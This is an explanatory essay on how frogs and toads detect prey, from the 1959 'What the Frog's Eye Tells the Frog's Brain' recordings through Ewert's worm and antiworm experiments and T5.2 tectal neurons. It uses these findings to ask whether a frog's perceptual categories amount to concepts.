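# Frog prey detection and the question of whether perceptual categories are concepts

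## What a concept is, and why the frog is a test case

Frogs find food by sight, and a hungry frog will snap at a fly, a beetle, or a lead pellet rolled past it. Biologists call this behaviour prey catching and have worked out much of how the frog's eye and brain produce it. Philosophers took up the case because the frog appears to sort what it sees into things worth snapping at and everything else, and they disagree about whether this sorting amounts to having a concept.

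The discussion goes back to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). The four researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded from single nerve fibres of the leopard frog and found some that respond to small dark moving objects. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also reported that a frog surrounded by food will starve if none of it moves, and that it chooses what to eat by size and movement alone. A dangled scrap of meat will therefore fool it, as will any other small moving object. Philosophers' stock example of such an object is a lead pellet.

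Naturalists have seen much the same. *Leopard frogs devouring small birds*, a short note based partly on captive animals, reports that movement incites a frog to attack almost anything it could swallow. ScienceBlog's *What do American bullfrogs eat when they're away from home?* describes a survey of more than 5,000 bullfrog stomachs from lakes and ponds on Vancouver Island, which held 18,814 identifiable remains of insects, spiders and crayfish, but also of snakes, turtles, birds and small mammals. Frogs presumably strike at an even wider range of things, since their stomachs hold only what they kept down.

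Three questions are easily confused here. The first, about physiology, is whether anything in the frog's nervous system groups the fly, the beetle and the pellet together, or whether the frog just happens to do the same thing with its tongue in all three cases. The second is what the nerve signal means if the same one occurs each time. It could stand for flies, for example, or food, or anything small and dark that moves. The third is whether a frog with such a signal has a concept, perhaps a concept of prey.

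Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A physiologist could find the cells that respond to all three objects and still not know whether their activity stands for food or for small moving things, because the two nearly always occur together in a pond. Someone could also be quite sure that the signal stands for food and still deny that the frog has any concept of food.

### Category, concept and content

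A perceptual category is a group of different things that an animal's senses treat as alike. A fly, a beetle and a pellet form one such category if the frog's eye and brain respond to them in the same way. An animal may group things together with one sense and separate them with another. *Anti-predator defences of a bombardier beetle* (Sugiura, 2018) reports how pond frogs responded to live bombardier beetles, which spray irritating chemicals at an attacker. Of the frogs that attacked, 67.9% stopped once their tongue touched the beetle, 25.0% took it into the mouth and spat it out at once, and 7.1% swallowed it. The frogs treated the beetle as prey by sight, but most put it in a different group once they touched or tasted it.

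We can call the set of stimuli that a frog or toad treats as prey its "prey category", a term neutral enough to leave open whether such a category is a concept.

People have perceptual categories too, and many of these never become concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l*. In his 2024 entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Nicholas Shea points out that listeners can hear an *r* as an *r* without having any representation of that sound that they could use in deliberate thinking.

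A concept is a mental representation of a kind or property that can be used in thought. If a frog had a concept of prey, some state inside it would represent prey and do more than trigger a tongue strike. For example, the same state might be involved when the frog expects prey at a spot where it fed yesterday. Shea defines concepts more strictly, as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Taken literally, this definition excludes the frog unless frogs deliberate. But he also notes that animal researchers use the word more loosely. They often ask only whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, and sometimes whether it can represent something more abstract than its senses provide. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much "thought" has to involve.

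A concept of prey would not require a biologist's understanding of prey. Shea distinguishes the concept from the conception, his term for the information a thinker has stored about the thing. Even if a frog had stored very little information about prey, that alone would not show that it lacks the concept.

Some philosophers would object to any talk of mental representations. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) distinguish three views: that concepts are mental representations, that they are abilities, and that they are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. They describe the first view as the default in cognitive science, and the frog literature mostly follows it. The choice matters less than it might seem, because the frog problem also arises if concepts are abilities. The concept of a cat might then be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences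 about them, and the question would be which abilities count as concepts. The frog can evidently tell some things from others, but it is much less clear whether it infers anything.

The content of a representation is the way it represents the world as being. The representation is correct if the world is that way, and a misrepresentation if it isn't. Suppose that a cell in the frog's brain becomes active as a pellet rolls by. If the activity means that food is there, the frog has misrepresented the pellet. If it means only that something small, dark and moving is there, the frog has made no mistake. The frog behaves the same way and gets no food in either case, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has misrepresented the pellet.

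Many philosophers think that a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything, so the pellet is important in these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two things a theory has to explain: why a state has any content at all, and why it has the particular content it does. A sceptic can challenge an account of the frog on either point.

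Shea warns that the phrase "picks out" can mislead here because it has two senses. It can mean that the frog snaps at something, which includes pellets, or that a representation refers to something, which may be only food. Concluding that the frog has a signal for pellets because it picks them out confuses the two senses.

### What a concept might require

Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a representation a concept. In a review of Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery (2026) notes that debate about concepts has revived after a lull of about fifteen years.

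On the least demanding view, to have a concept of prey is just to tell prey from the rest of the scene and act on it suitably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) notes that almost any evidence that an animal represents the world would then also be evidence that it has concepts.

Other philosophers require that a concept can be used correctly or incorrectly. In its mild form, this means only that the frog's representation could be wrong, as it may be with the pellet. Donald Davidson's requirement was much stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, and he thought only a creature that interprets speech could understand that. A frog might well meet the mild requirement but not Davidson's, since it could make mistakes without understanding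 that mistakes are possible.

Other demands concern what the animal can do with the representation. Gareth Evans held that concepts must recombine, so a thinker who can think that this fly is near and that beetle is far away must also be able to think that the fly is far away and the beetle near. Another demand is that the animal can use the representation when no stimulus is present, as a frog would if it used its prey category with nothing small and moving in view. Elisabeth Camp, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* summarises, combines these two demands and argues that some animals without language meet both. Robert Brandom instead focuses on inference, and compares animals' representations to thermometers, which respond reliably to one feature of their surroundings without inferring anything from it.

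On the most restrictive views, having a concept requires language. John McDowell ties having a concept to being able to justify judgements that use it, and people usually justify a judgement by putting their reasons into words.

Experiments with human infants show that it is possible to sort things by a feature without using that feature in thought. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the evidence in its review of Ned Block's 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Infants under about eleven months fix their eyes on a red disc against a green background, so they evidently see the difference in colour. Yet if a red object passes behind a screen and a green one comes out, they often show no surprise, although a change of shape surprises them. Block concludes that they see colours without activating any concepts of colour.

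The reviewer accepts that much but objects to Block's further claim that infants lack the concepts altogether. Infants may have the concepts but not use them, because colour is a poor guide to whether an object is still the same one. After two or three training sessions, they do begin to notice the change in colour. The same objection applies to frogs. A frog that uses its prey category only for catching prey might be unable to use it for anything else, or it might never have had a reason to.

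### From the eye to the brain

Light enters the frog's eye and falls on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back. Lettvin and colleagues estimated that the retina has about one million receptors, the rods and cones that respond to light. The receptors pass signals to between 2.5 and 3.5 million connecting cells, which in turn signal about half a million ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell has one long fibre that leaves the eye, and together these fibres make up the optic nerve.

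A single ganglion cell receives signals that started in many thousands of receptors, and a single receptor contributes to a great many ganglion cells. Lettvin and colleagues remarked that this would be a bad design for sending the brain a point-by-point copy of the image. It makes more sense if each ganglion cell responds to some feature of a whole patch of the scene. A detector is a nerve cell, or a group of them, that responds strongly to one sort of stimulus and weakly to others. A cell responds by firing, sending brief electrical impulses along its fibre, and a stronger response usually means more impulses per second.

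This patch is the cell's receptive field, the part of the visual scene where a stimulus can change the cell's activity. Haldan Keffer Hartline, who introduced the term in work on the frog, applied it to the matching region of the retina, but the two uses are nearly equivalent. The fields of neighbouring ganglion cells overlap a great deal, so a single fly normally falls within many of them.

Researchers measure the size of a receptive field, and of anything a frog sees, in degrees of visual angle. This is the angle between two lines that run from the eye to opposite edges of the object. A little finger at arm's length covers about 1°, and the full moon about half that. A fly-sized object about an eighth of an inch (three millimetres) across covers 1° when it is seven inches from the frog's eye. The fibres that Lettvin and colleagues studied had receptive fields roughly 2° to 15° wide.

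Objects of different sizes can cover the same visual angle. A crow 45 centimetres long also covers 1° when it is about 26 metres away. A cell that responded to anything 1° wide could not, by itself, distinguish the crow from the fly.

The optic nerve from each eye crosses to the opposite side of the brain and ends mainly in the optic tectum, the chief visual centre of the frog's midbrain. The fibres are jumbled within the nerve, and two adjacent ones probably come from quite different parts of the retina. Their endings in the tectum, however, form continuous maps, so that neighbouring points in the scene correspond to neighbouring points in the tissue. The tectum has about 250,000 cells beneath these endings, half as many as the incoming fibres. The cells that Lettvin and colleagues sampled had much larger receptive fields than the fibres, all over 30°, and behaved quite differently. So the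 brain does a good deal of further processing after the signals leave the eye.

The pretectum lies just in front of the tectum and also receives signals from the eye. Many of its cells respond to large or threatening objects, and they inhibit the tectum, making cells there less likely to fire.

### Why a frog

Lettvin and colleagues chose the frog partly because it keeps its eyes still. A frog moves its eyes only to steady the image when its body tilts, as on a rocking lily pad, whereas human eyes also dart about and follow whatever moves. An experimenter can therefore hold an object in front of a motionless frog and know where on the retina its image falls. The frog also has no fovea, the small spot of sharpest vision that people point at whatever interests them, so one part of its retina is much like any other.

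They also liked how simple the connections are. The human eye sends fibres both to the midbrain and to a relay station on the way to the cortex, whereas the frog, they wrote, has a single visual system. Later research on the pretectum showed that this is a little too simple. Still, the route from a passing fly to a snap of the tongue is short. Signals pass from receptor to connecting cell to ganglion cell to tectum, and then to the hindbrain centres that drive the muscles. Researchers can put an electrode at most of these stages.

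Frogs also have no speech to confuse the question. With people, the best evidence of a concept is usually what they say, and it is hard to know how much of the achievement depends on language. Without speech, though, there can seem to be no evidence at all. Davidson borrowed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and ends up barking at the wrong tree, an oak. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree in the yard, or in the tree that smells best? Davidson thought that nothing could settle it. Researchers who study frogs have more evidence, because they can change an object's size, shape or movement one at a time and see at what point the cell stops firing and the frog stops snapping.

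Because the frog is such a simple case, though, we could conclude nothing about birds that store food if it turned out to have no concepts. Some of these birds retrieve the perishable items first, and those that have stolen food themselves move their stores if another bird watched them hide it. A finding that the frog does have concepts would apply much more widely, since most animals that hunt by sight do at least as much sorting as a frog does.

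## The 1959 experiments

### What spots of light had shown

Before the 1959 paper, physiologists had mostly tested the frog's retina with small spots of light. Hartline reported such tests in 1938 (reprinted in Ratliff 1974). He took an eye from a large bullfrog, cut away the front half and drained it to expose the nerve fibres running across the inner surface of the retina. He dissected out a small bundle of these fibres and kept dividing it until only one fibre still carried impulses, then lifted the cut end onto an electrode. Very few attempts worked, and the fibre rarely lasted more than an hour or two.

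He found that different fibres responded to the same light in different ways. Just under 20% fired for as long as the light stayed on. At least half gave a short burst when the light came on and another when it went off, with nothing in between. The remaining 30% or so fired only after the light went off. Physiologists came to call these on, on-off and off fibres. A brighter spot, or one nearer the middle of the receptive field, made a fibre fire more strongly but almost never changed its type. The type also didn't depend on whether the frog had spent the previous two days in darkness or several hours in bright sunlight.

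In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow extended this work by comparing the centre of a receptive field with its edge. In off fibres, dimming at the edge added to the effect of dimming at the centre. In on-off fibres, a light at the centre produced a much weaker burst if another light came on at the far edge. An on-off fibre seemed to measure how unevenly light fell across its field, and Barlow found such fibres very sensitive to movement. He also noticed that some cells responded best to small stimuli. According to Ratliff, Barlow called these cells "fly detectors", so the idea of an insect detector in the frog's eye predates the "bug perceivers" by six years.

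### Objects instead of spots

Lettvin and colleagues thought that results like these could be true but misleading. A spot of light has a size, an edge and a curvature as well as a brightness. If a fibre responds to one of those other features, an experimenter who only switches the spot on and off may never find out. They compared the problem to learning the code of a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station. The man is looking at a distribution of light, but if his code has words only for the types of things he sees in the sky, nobody will work it out by flashing lights at him.

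Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts decided to show the frog as wide a range of things as they could, including food, objects it would flee from and geometrical figures, some still and some moving. They would then look for what the effective stimuli had in common. They credited part of this approach to Oliver Selfridge, who was building machines to recognise patterns.

*Neurophysiology*, a progress report from the same laboratory by McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues, includes an earlier note by Lettvin and Maturana that lists only three groups of fibres, none of them the convexity detectors. Lettvin and Maturana considered the three groups established "beyond doubt", but they suspected that one of them, which responded to edges and contrast, was really two. By 1959 they had split it, and one of the two resulting groups was the convexity detectors.

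The researchers stretched a leopard frog (*Rana pipiens*) out on a cork platform and covered it with moist cloth. A frog held like this stays still unless something hurts it. They opened a small flap of bone, either behind the eye to reach the optic nerve or over the brain to reach the tectum, and inserted a fine metal electrode. In the nerve they could record from single fibres, including the very thin ones that lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction. These unmyelinated fibres outnumber the myelinated ones by about thirty to one. In the tectum they could record from a cluster of endings at once, so differences between individual fibres cancelled out.

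The frog's eye was at the centre of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches (36 centimetres) across and matte grey on the inside. Small magnets held the test objects against the inner surface, and an experimenter moved them by sliding a larger magnet over the outside by hand. The objects included a black disc about 1° wide and a rectangle 30° long and 12° wide. A light sensor aimed at the field recorded when an object entered and left it.

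Lettvin, Maturana and their two colleagues judged the responses mainly by ear. In their 1961 paper *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, they explained that they listened to the impulses and made records only to illustrate their publications. They wanted to know which events produced the most and least firing, and what they could change about an object without changing the response. They had found early on that keeping records led them to standardise the method too soon.

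### The four operations

Lettvin and colleagues used this evidence to sort nearly all the fibres into four groups, each performing what they called an operation on the image. The responses of all four groups hardly changed when the researchers dimmed the light to less than a three-hundredth of its original level, where they could barely see the object themselves.

| Group | What excites it | After the object stops | Field width, 1959 | Field width, 1961 |
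|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | Any sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background | Firing continues | about 2° | 2–4° |
| Convexity detectors | A dark, curved edge that moves or has moved | Firing continues if the object is small enough | 7° in the example given | 3–5° |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any distinct edge in motion, more strongly if it moves fast | Firing ends | about 12° | 7–11° |
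| Dimming detectors | Darkening anywhere in the field, most strongly at the centre | Firing is prolonged if the object is large and dark | about 15° | about 15° |

A few further fibres measured how dark it was over a wide area and seemed to have no distinct receptive field.

Three of the four groups matched types that Hartline already knew. The contrast detectors corresponded to his "on" fibres, the moving-edge detectors to his "on-off" fibres and the dimming detectors to his "off" fibres. Only the convexity detectors were new. The researchers explained in 1961 that these had been missed because a stationary spot of light has no effect on them. Hartline's technique may also have favoured the other groups. "On-off" and "off" fibres made up about 80% of his sample, but if the 1959 matching is right, they belong to the sheathed fibres, which are only about 3% of the optic nerve.

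Recordings from the tectum provided separate evidence that the groups were real. As the electrode moved down from the surface, it reached the endings of the contrast detectors first, then those of the convexity detectors, the moving-edge detectors, and finally the dimming detectors. Each layer formed its own map of the scene, and the four maps lined up, so a tectal cell with a branch running up through all four layers could receive all four kinds of signal about the same place.

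The researchers also cut one optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months for it to grow back. The fibres returned to the right regions of the map and, as far as the researchers could tell, to the right layers. The map was somewhat blurred. In one frog, 90 days after the cut, the fibres ending at a single point covered about 30° of the scene instead of the usual 15°. But the groups of fibres had not mixed, which would be surprising if the experimenters had merely invented them.

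This evidence is weakest for the distinction philosophers most need, between contrast detectors and convexity detectors. Their layers were the least distinct, and some fibres fell between the two groups. Some convexity detectors responded well to edges that were only very slightly curved. Others were hard to set firing indefinitely and behaved more like general edge detectors, although none responded to a straight edge. Lettvin and colleagues reported these cases and still considered the division very marked.

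### The convexity detector

A convexity detector fired while a dark object 3° wide or less (up to about nine millimetres across at seven inches) crossed its field, and stopped when the object left. If the object came in and stayed, the detector could go on firing for a long time. Switching the lights on or off did not make it fire.

A straight edge had no effect, whether it moved through the field or stopped there. A fibre with a field about 7° wide did not respond to a dark square 8° on each side when the square moved with one side in front, but it responded well when a corner went first. The fibre fired more as the edge curved more sharply, up to a maximum when the object was about half as wide as the field. Below about 1°, the response to an object crossing the field began to weaken, but an object that entered and stopped still set off sustained firing. The smallest object that worked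 was under a twentieth of a degree wide, a speck of about 0.15 millimetres on the hemisphere.

The fibre responds to the corner of a large object as well as to small objects. Its sustained firing is more selective, because it usually kept firing indefinitely only for an object wholly or almost wholly inside its field, where a large square cannot fit.

The name "convexity detector" may overstate what these cells do. In 1963 Michael Gaze and Marcus Jacobson objected that the cells do not respond to convexity as such, and that under some conditions a straight edge can work as well as a curved one. On their view, the response depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition within the receptive field. Ratliff explained how such a balance could produce an apparent preference for corners. Excited points in the retina inhibit their neighbours, and the effect weakens with distance. A point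 in the middle of a large square has excited neighbours on every side, but a point at the corner has far fewer, so it receives much less inhibition. Points in a small object would also receive less inhibition. If this is right, the retina can respond more strongly to small and pointed things without any mechanism that measures curvature.

Jerky movement excited the fibre more than smooth movement did, provided that the jerks came more than half a second apart. Once an object had stopped, a shift that the experimenter could barely see markedly increased the firing, which then died down slowly. A tenth of a second of darkness ended the sustained firing, and it did not resume when the light returned unless the object moved again, if only slightly. A contrast detector, by comparison, started firing again soon after the light came back.

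The object's darkness made little difference as long as its edge was clear. A grey disc only slightly darker than the background worked much better than a disc with a very dark centre that faded towards the rim. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect unless they stood out far enough from it to cast a shadow at their edge.

Patterns of checks or closely spaced dots had little or no effect when the whole pattern moved together. If one dot moved differently from the rest, the fibre responded as though that dot were alone. Two or three separate spots moving together inside the field were less effective than a single larger spot.

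The best-known demonstration combined several of these findings. Lettvin and colleagues took a large colour photograph of flowers and grass from a frog's-eye view and waved it about seven inches from the eye. The fibre did not respond, although the picture must have been full of small dark shapes with curved edges. They then used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1° wide, across the still picture, and the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the response disappeared. The fibre responds only when something small moves relative to its surroundings, so an insect sitting on a reed that sways with all the others would presumably not excite it.

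The best stimulus for a convexity detector is a dark object that enters the field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. A fly walking over a leaf in short runs fits this description much better than one that flies straight past. People often say that the cells respond to small, dark, fast-moving objects, but "fast-moving" is wrong. Speed made a great difference to the moving-edge detectors. *Inf1 CG, VMA lecture 3* (Alcorn and Thompson, 2010), notes for a university course on cognition, is more accurate and mentions the preference for jerky, erratic motion.

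### From recordings to "bug perceivers"

Lettvin and colleagues recorded impulses in a frog's nerve fibres while someone moved objects of known size and shape in front of it. They named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most, and they took a fibre's firing to measure how much of that quality was present. They inferred the connection to bugs from these recordings. They used the phrase "bug perceivers" only in their conclusion, where they applied it to the convexity detectors and asked whether one could better describe a system for detecting "an accessible bug".

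The recordings give this suggestion some support. A fibre that does not respond to swaying grass, passing clouds or the edges of large objects, but fires when something small stops and starts nearby, would be very useful to an animal that eats insects. But the researchers described convexity detectors' responses to discs, squares, dots and the fly-sized object on the photograph, not to a live insect, and they reported no comparison between an insect and a disc of the same size. The word "accessible" also goes beyond the evidence, since a distant crow can cover the same visual angle as a nearby fly.

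"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" says that the eye speaks to the brain in a "language already highly organized and interpreted". The recordings show that the signals are organised, since each fibre responds to a pattern spread over part of the scene and the fibres of each group come together in the tectum. The experiments also support "interpreted" well if it means that the retina discards most of the image and passes on a few useful features. They don't show that a fibre's firing already stands for a bug, and perhaps no recording from the optic nerve could. Many philosophers think that what a signal stands for depends partly on what the rest of the animal does with it.

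Other physiologists initially doubted even the findings. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of what the group reported. They were especially surprised that some fibres responded to movement in one direction but not the opposite one. Barlow then remembered some "funny" results from his own frogs a few years earlier, in which certain cells had seemed to respond more to one direction. He had been testing a different hypothesis and hadn't followed them up. He was fully convinced only when he and Richard Hill found the same effect in rabbits.

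Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper in which Barlow, Hill and William Levick largely agree with the group's ideas but "do not feel happy with the names they give their units".

Barlow argued in 1969 that the difficult part of recognising a pattern is to avoid responding to other things that share some of its features. This helps explain why a name like "bug perceiver" is hard to justify. By Barlow's standard, the convexity detector does well with grass, shadows and straight edges but badly with pellets and scraps of meat, because any small, dark object with a suitably jerky movement will excite it. Later experiments confirmed that cells in the frog's retina are not specific to prey.

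### What the experiments left open

The frogs were stretched out on a cork platform and couldn't hunt, so the experiments could not connect the firing of any fibre with a snap of the tongue. They also don't show which group of fibres matters most for feeding. The contrast detectors respond to any sharp edge, and by the researchers' 1961 account an object 1° wide can also excite the moving-edge detectors, so a passing fly should excite at least three of the four groups. The frog's brain might use the convexity detectors alone to find food, or some combination of groups.

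In their introduction, Lettvin and colleagues made several claims about feeding, including the famous one that a frog will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving. They gave no data for these claims, and later studies have qualified the one about motionless food. That claim also doesn't follow from the recordings, because the contrast detectors keep responding to an edge after it stops moving. The eye therefore sends the brain signals about stationary objects, though the recordings don't show how the brain uses them.

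Ten years later, Tom Reuter found some indirect evidence of a link with feeding. He compared tadpoles, which live mainly on algae and on microscopic or dead animals, with adult frogs, which catch lively prey. Ratliff reports that cells that respond to small dark spots were rare in the tadpoles and numerous in the adults, while the simpler types of cell were about equally common in both. This is what we would expect if the cells help the frog catch food, but it doesn't show that their firing triggers a strike.

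The 1959 paper doesn't report how many frogs the researchers used or how many fibres of each type they found, and it gives no averages or measures of variation. Lettvin and colleagues wrote in defence that examining curvature alone would have required testing at least every arrangement of three spots, moving in a large variety of ways. They preferred to describe simply what each group of fibres seemed to detect. They also had evidence that the brain sends fibres back to the retina and may alter the sensitivity of the cells there, which made precise measurements in an intact animal less attractive.

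This approach suited discovery, because an experimenter who committed early to a fixed set of stimuli might never have tried the photograph. But it makes the classification depend on what the researchers happened to try and what they listened for. Ratliff made this complaint about the whole field. He argued that an experimenter's interests influence the choice of stimuli, and the stimuli influence what the cell appears to do, so many cells would fit equally well into several classes.

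In the summary of the 1959 paper, Lettvin and colleagues wrote that their interpretation "applies only to the frog". Two years later they added that neither the anatomy nor the four operations were the same in mammals, or even in other amphibians. This limit matters because much of the later work on prey catching used toads.

### The 1960 and 1961 papers

The 1959 paper appeared in an engineering journal. In 1960 the same four researchers, now with Maturana as first author, published a longer account for physiologists. They counted five classes of fibre instead of four, because they gave the rare fibres that measure darkness their own class. They also renamed the convexity detectors "convex edge detectors".

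Alcorn and Thompson reproduce some of its recordings from one of these fibres. A moving object 1° wide produced intense firing, and a stationary object of the same size produced a strong initial response. A moving bar produced no response, even though the light sensor's trace shows that it darkened the scene. This last recording is a useful control because it shows that darkening alone does not excite the fibre.

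The name changed again in 1961, when Lettvin and colleagues called the same group "movement-gated, dark convex boundary detectors". The new name lists the conditions they had tested and does not mention bugs. They also reported that the long-lasting discharge began when a small target moved towards the centre of the receptive field and stopped before reaching it. If the target had come in along the same path a few seconds earlier, the discharge might not begin.

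They also tried to match the five classes of fibre to the five shapes of ganglion cell that anatomists had drawn in the 1890s. They reasoned that ganglion cells with larger branching trees should have larger receptive fields, so they assigned the convexity detectors to a fairly small type of cell. Its branches collect signals at several depths of the retina, so it might combine information about edges and dimming. They called the scheme provisional, "a program rather than a solution".

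The 1961 paper also describes cells further into the brain, in the tectum. The researchers had examined well over a hundred of these cells and described two extreme types. One type, "newness neurons", had fields about 30° wide and fired when an object moved across the field. A second pass along the same path within five to ten seconds had no effect, but a pass at right angles to the first still made them fire.

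"Sameness neurons" covered nearly the whole visual scene and responded best to targets about 3° wide. Once a small dark object made one of these cells fire, the cell kept firing at a low rate while the object stayed in view, with a burst whenever the object turned or jerked. If the object stayed perfectly still for about two minutes, the firing stopped, and small, slow movements of the object did not restart it. Lettvin and colleagues admitted they were somewhat embarrassed to describe single cells in terms usually reserved for whole animals.

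The experimenters were most hesitant about how some of these cells responded to two targets. One target moved back and forth regularly, and the cell gave a burst each time the target turned. The experimenters then brought in a second target and moved it erratically, and the bursts soon matched its turns instead. When the second target stopped, several seconds passed before the cell responded again to the first, which had been moving all along.

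## How the brain separates prey from other moving things

### Why the retina is not enough

After 1959 the German physiologists Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls measured how each of the four main classes of ganglion cells responds to moving objects. They found that no class responds only to prey. The classes differ in the sizes, contrasts and movements they respond to most strongly, and the brain can use those differences.

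The pair then looked further in, at the tectum. Ewert recounts in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that they found cells there with quite complicated responses, some of which also responded to touch on the skin, but none that seemed able to recognise prey. Their radical conclusion was that a frog may not recognise what it sees until it has reacted to it. If so, the fly and the pellet might have nothing in common inside the frog except the strike they both trigger.

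Jörg-Peter Ewert, a zoologist at the University of Kassel who began studying toads in the 1960s, thought this was wrong. A hunting toad turns towards a moving object, walks up to it, looks at it with both eyes, and snaps. Toads seldom even turn towards something without the features of prey, and the shapes that make them turn are the same ones that make them snap. So a toad must separate prey from other things before it first moves. We can't tell from behaviour alone where in the brain this happens, and Ewert spent much of his career trying to find out.

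Later researchers numbered the classes of ganglion cells R1 to R4. The receptive fields and responses of R3 and R4 fit the moving-edge and dimming detectors named in 1959, but the convexity detectors are harder to match. Their field size suggests R2, the class with fields of 4–6°. But a moment of darkness ended their sustained firing, and in a list that Ewert published later, darkness has this effect on R1 and not on R2. Perhaps the classes don't correspond exactly, or perhaps one of the descriptions is mistaken. A finding about R2 cells in a common toad therefore may not apply to the "bug perceivers" of a leopard frog.

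### Cardboard prey

Ewert put a common toad (*Bufo bufo*) in a small glass cylinder and moved a piece of black cardboard around it at a constant speed, against a white background. A toad that treats the cardboard as prey turns repeatedly to face it as it moves, and Ewert counted these turns.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, explain why the count is a fair measure. If a toad follows the object without a break, then

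R × T = c

where R is the number of turns per minute, T is the average angle of a turn and c is the angle the object travels in a minute. They moved their objects at 20° a second, or 1,200° a minute. A toad that turned 40° at a time and never lost interest would therefore make 30 turns a minute, and one that let the object go by for part of the time would make fewer. They took R as an index of how probable it was that the object fitted the toad's prey category.

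Ewert described each rectangle by its length parallel to the direction of movement (*ep*) and its length across that direction (*ea*). He began with a square 2.5 millimetres on each side and enlarged it in three ways.

| What changes | ep | ea | What the toad does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length along the movement | 2.5 to 40 mm | 2.5 mm | Turns more often, up to a limit |
| Length across the movement | 2.5 mm | 2.5 to 40 mm | Turns less and less often |
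| Both together (squares) | 2.5 to 40 mm | same as ep | Turns towards small squares, avoids large ones |

A toad hunts a bar measuring 2.5 by 20 millimetres when the bar lies flat and moves lengthwise, like a worm. It hardly ever turns towards the same bar standing on end and moving sideways along the same path. The bar's area, blackness and speed are the same in both cases, but standing it on end reduces its length along the direction of movement (ep) from 20 millimetres to 2.5 and increases its length across that direction (ea) from 2.5 to 20. In the laboratory's jargon, the bar is a "worm" when it moves lengthwise and an "antiworm" when it moves crosswise.

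Toads distinguish prey by how a shape is oriented relative to its direction of motion, not simply by whether it is horizontal or upright. Ewert's group showed this by changing the direction of movement. When the bars moved vertically, toads treated an upright bar as a worm and a horizontal bar as an antiworm. A millipede therefore counts as prey whether it walks along the ground or climbs a blade of grass.

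The preference also did not depend on whether the bar moved smoothly or in steps, on its speed within the range toads can see, or on its distance within the range at which they hunt. The pattern was the same with white bars on a black background, though the toads discriminated less sharply.

Toads snap at the front end of a black bar moving lengthwise, which in a real worm or millipede would usually be the head. When the bar is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. Ewert's explanation is that toads aim where the scene gets darker. A black bar darkens the scene at its front, where it covers the background, while a white bar darkens it at the back, where the background reappears. So the toad prefers darkening edges rather than heads as such, but in real prey the darkening edge is normally at the head.

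This rule for finding food is crude but not arbitrary. Beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes all have narrow bodies and move lengthwise. A snake, which eats toads, presents a tall edge moving sideways when it raises its head and swings its coils.

### From the eye to the T5.2 neuron

Ewert and colleagues next asked which cells in the toad's visual system respond to these bars in the same way as the toad does. They compared the behaviour of 20 toads with recordings from six classes of cell. For each class they calculated two correlations between the cells' firing and the toads' turning, one as the bar grew crosswise and one as it grew lengthwise. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves for firing and turning had exactly the same shape.

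| Class | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation, crosswise bars | Correlation, lengthwise bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Pretectum | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5.1 | Tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5.2 | Tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Lengthwise bars don't separate the classes at all. The crosswise bars do, and there the T5.2 neurons of the tectum match the toad best.

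The R2 cells of the retina come close, however, and a gap of 0.1 is not much to rest a theory on. Each curve had only five points, and the toads that turned were not the toads whose cells the researchers recorded. A correlation also compares only the shapes of two curves. A cell could fall off in the right way as the bar got taller and still fire far too much at every height. For this reason Ewert and colleagues also calculated an index of discrimination,

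D = (W − A) / (W + A)

where W is the average response to a lengthwise bar and A the response to the same bar moved crosswise. If a toad made 30 turns towards the first and 10 towards the second, D would be 0.5. If it made none towards the second, D would be 1, a clear yes-or-no decision. On this measure too the T5.2 neurons came closest to the toad.

They called a cell "sensitive" if its response changed with the shape of the moving bar, and found such cells in the retina, the pretectum and the tectum. They called the T5.2 neurons "selective" because their responses followed the toad's preference. They kept the strongest term, "specific", for a cell that responded to only one configuration, and they found no such cell.

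In 1974, Ewert proposed that a T5.2 neuron gets this preference by combining excitation and inhibition from other neurons. The excitation comes from T5.1 neurons, which are also in the tectum. These combine signals from R2 and R3 cells and fire more for objects that are longer in the direction they move. The inhibition comes from TH3 neurons in the pretectum, which combine signals from R3 and R4 cells and fire more for objects that are longer perpendicular to that direction.

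When the 20-millimetre bar moves lengthwise, the T5.1 neurons fire strongly and the TH3 neurons weakly, so the T5.2 neuron receives strong excitation and little inhibition, and fires. When the bar moves crosswise, the T5.1 neurons fire weakly and the TH3 neurons strongly, so the T5.2 neuron stays nearly silent. A large square excites both the T5.1 and TH3 neurons, and the T5.2 neuron responds at an intermediate level. Another type of tectal cell, T5.4, responds best to big compact objects and probably helps to trigger escape.

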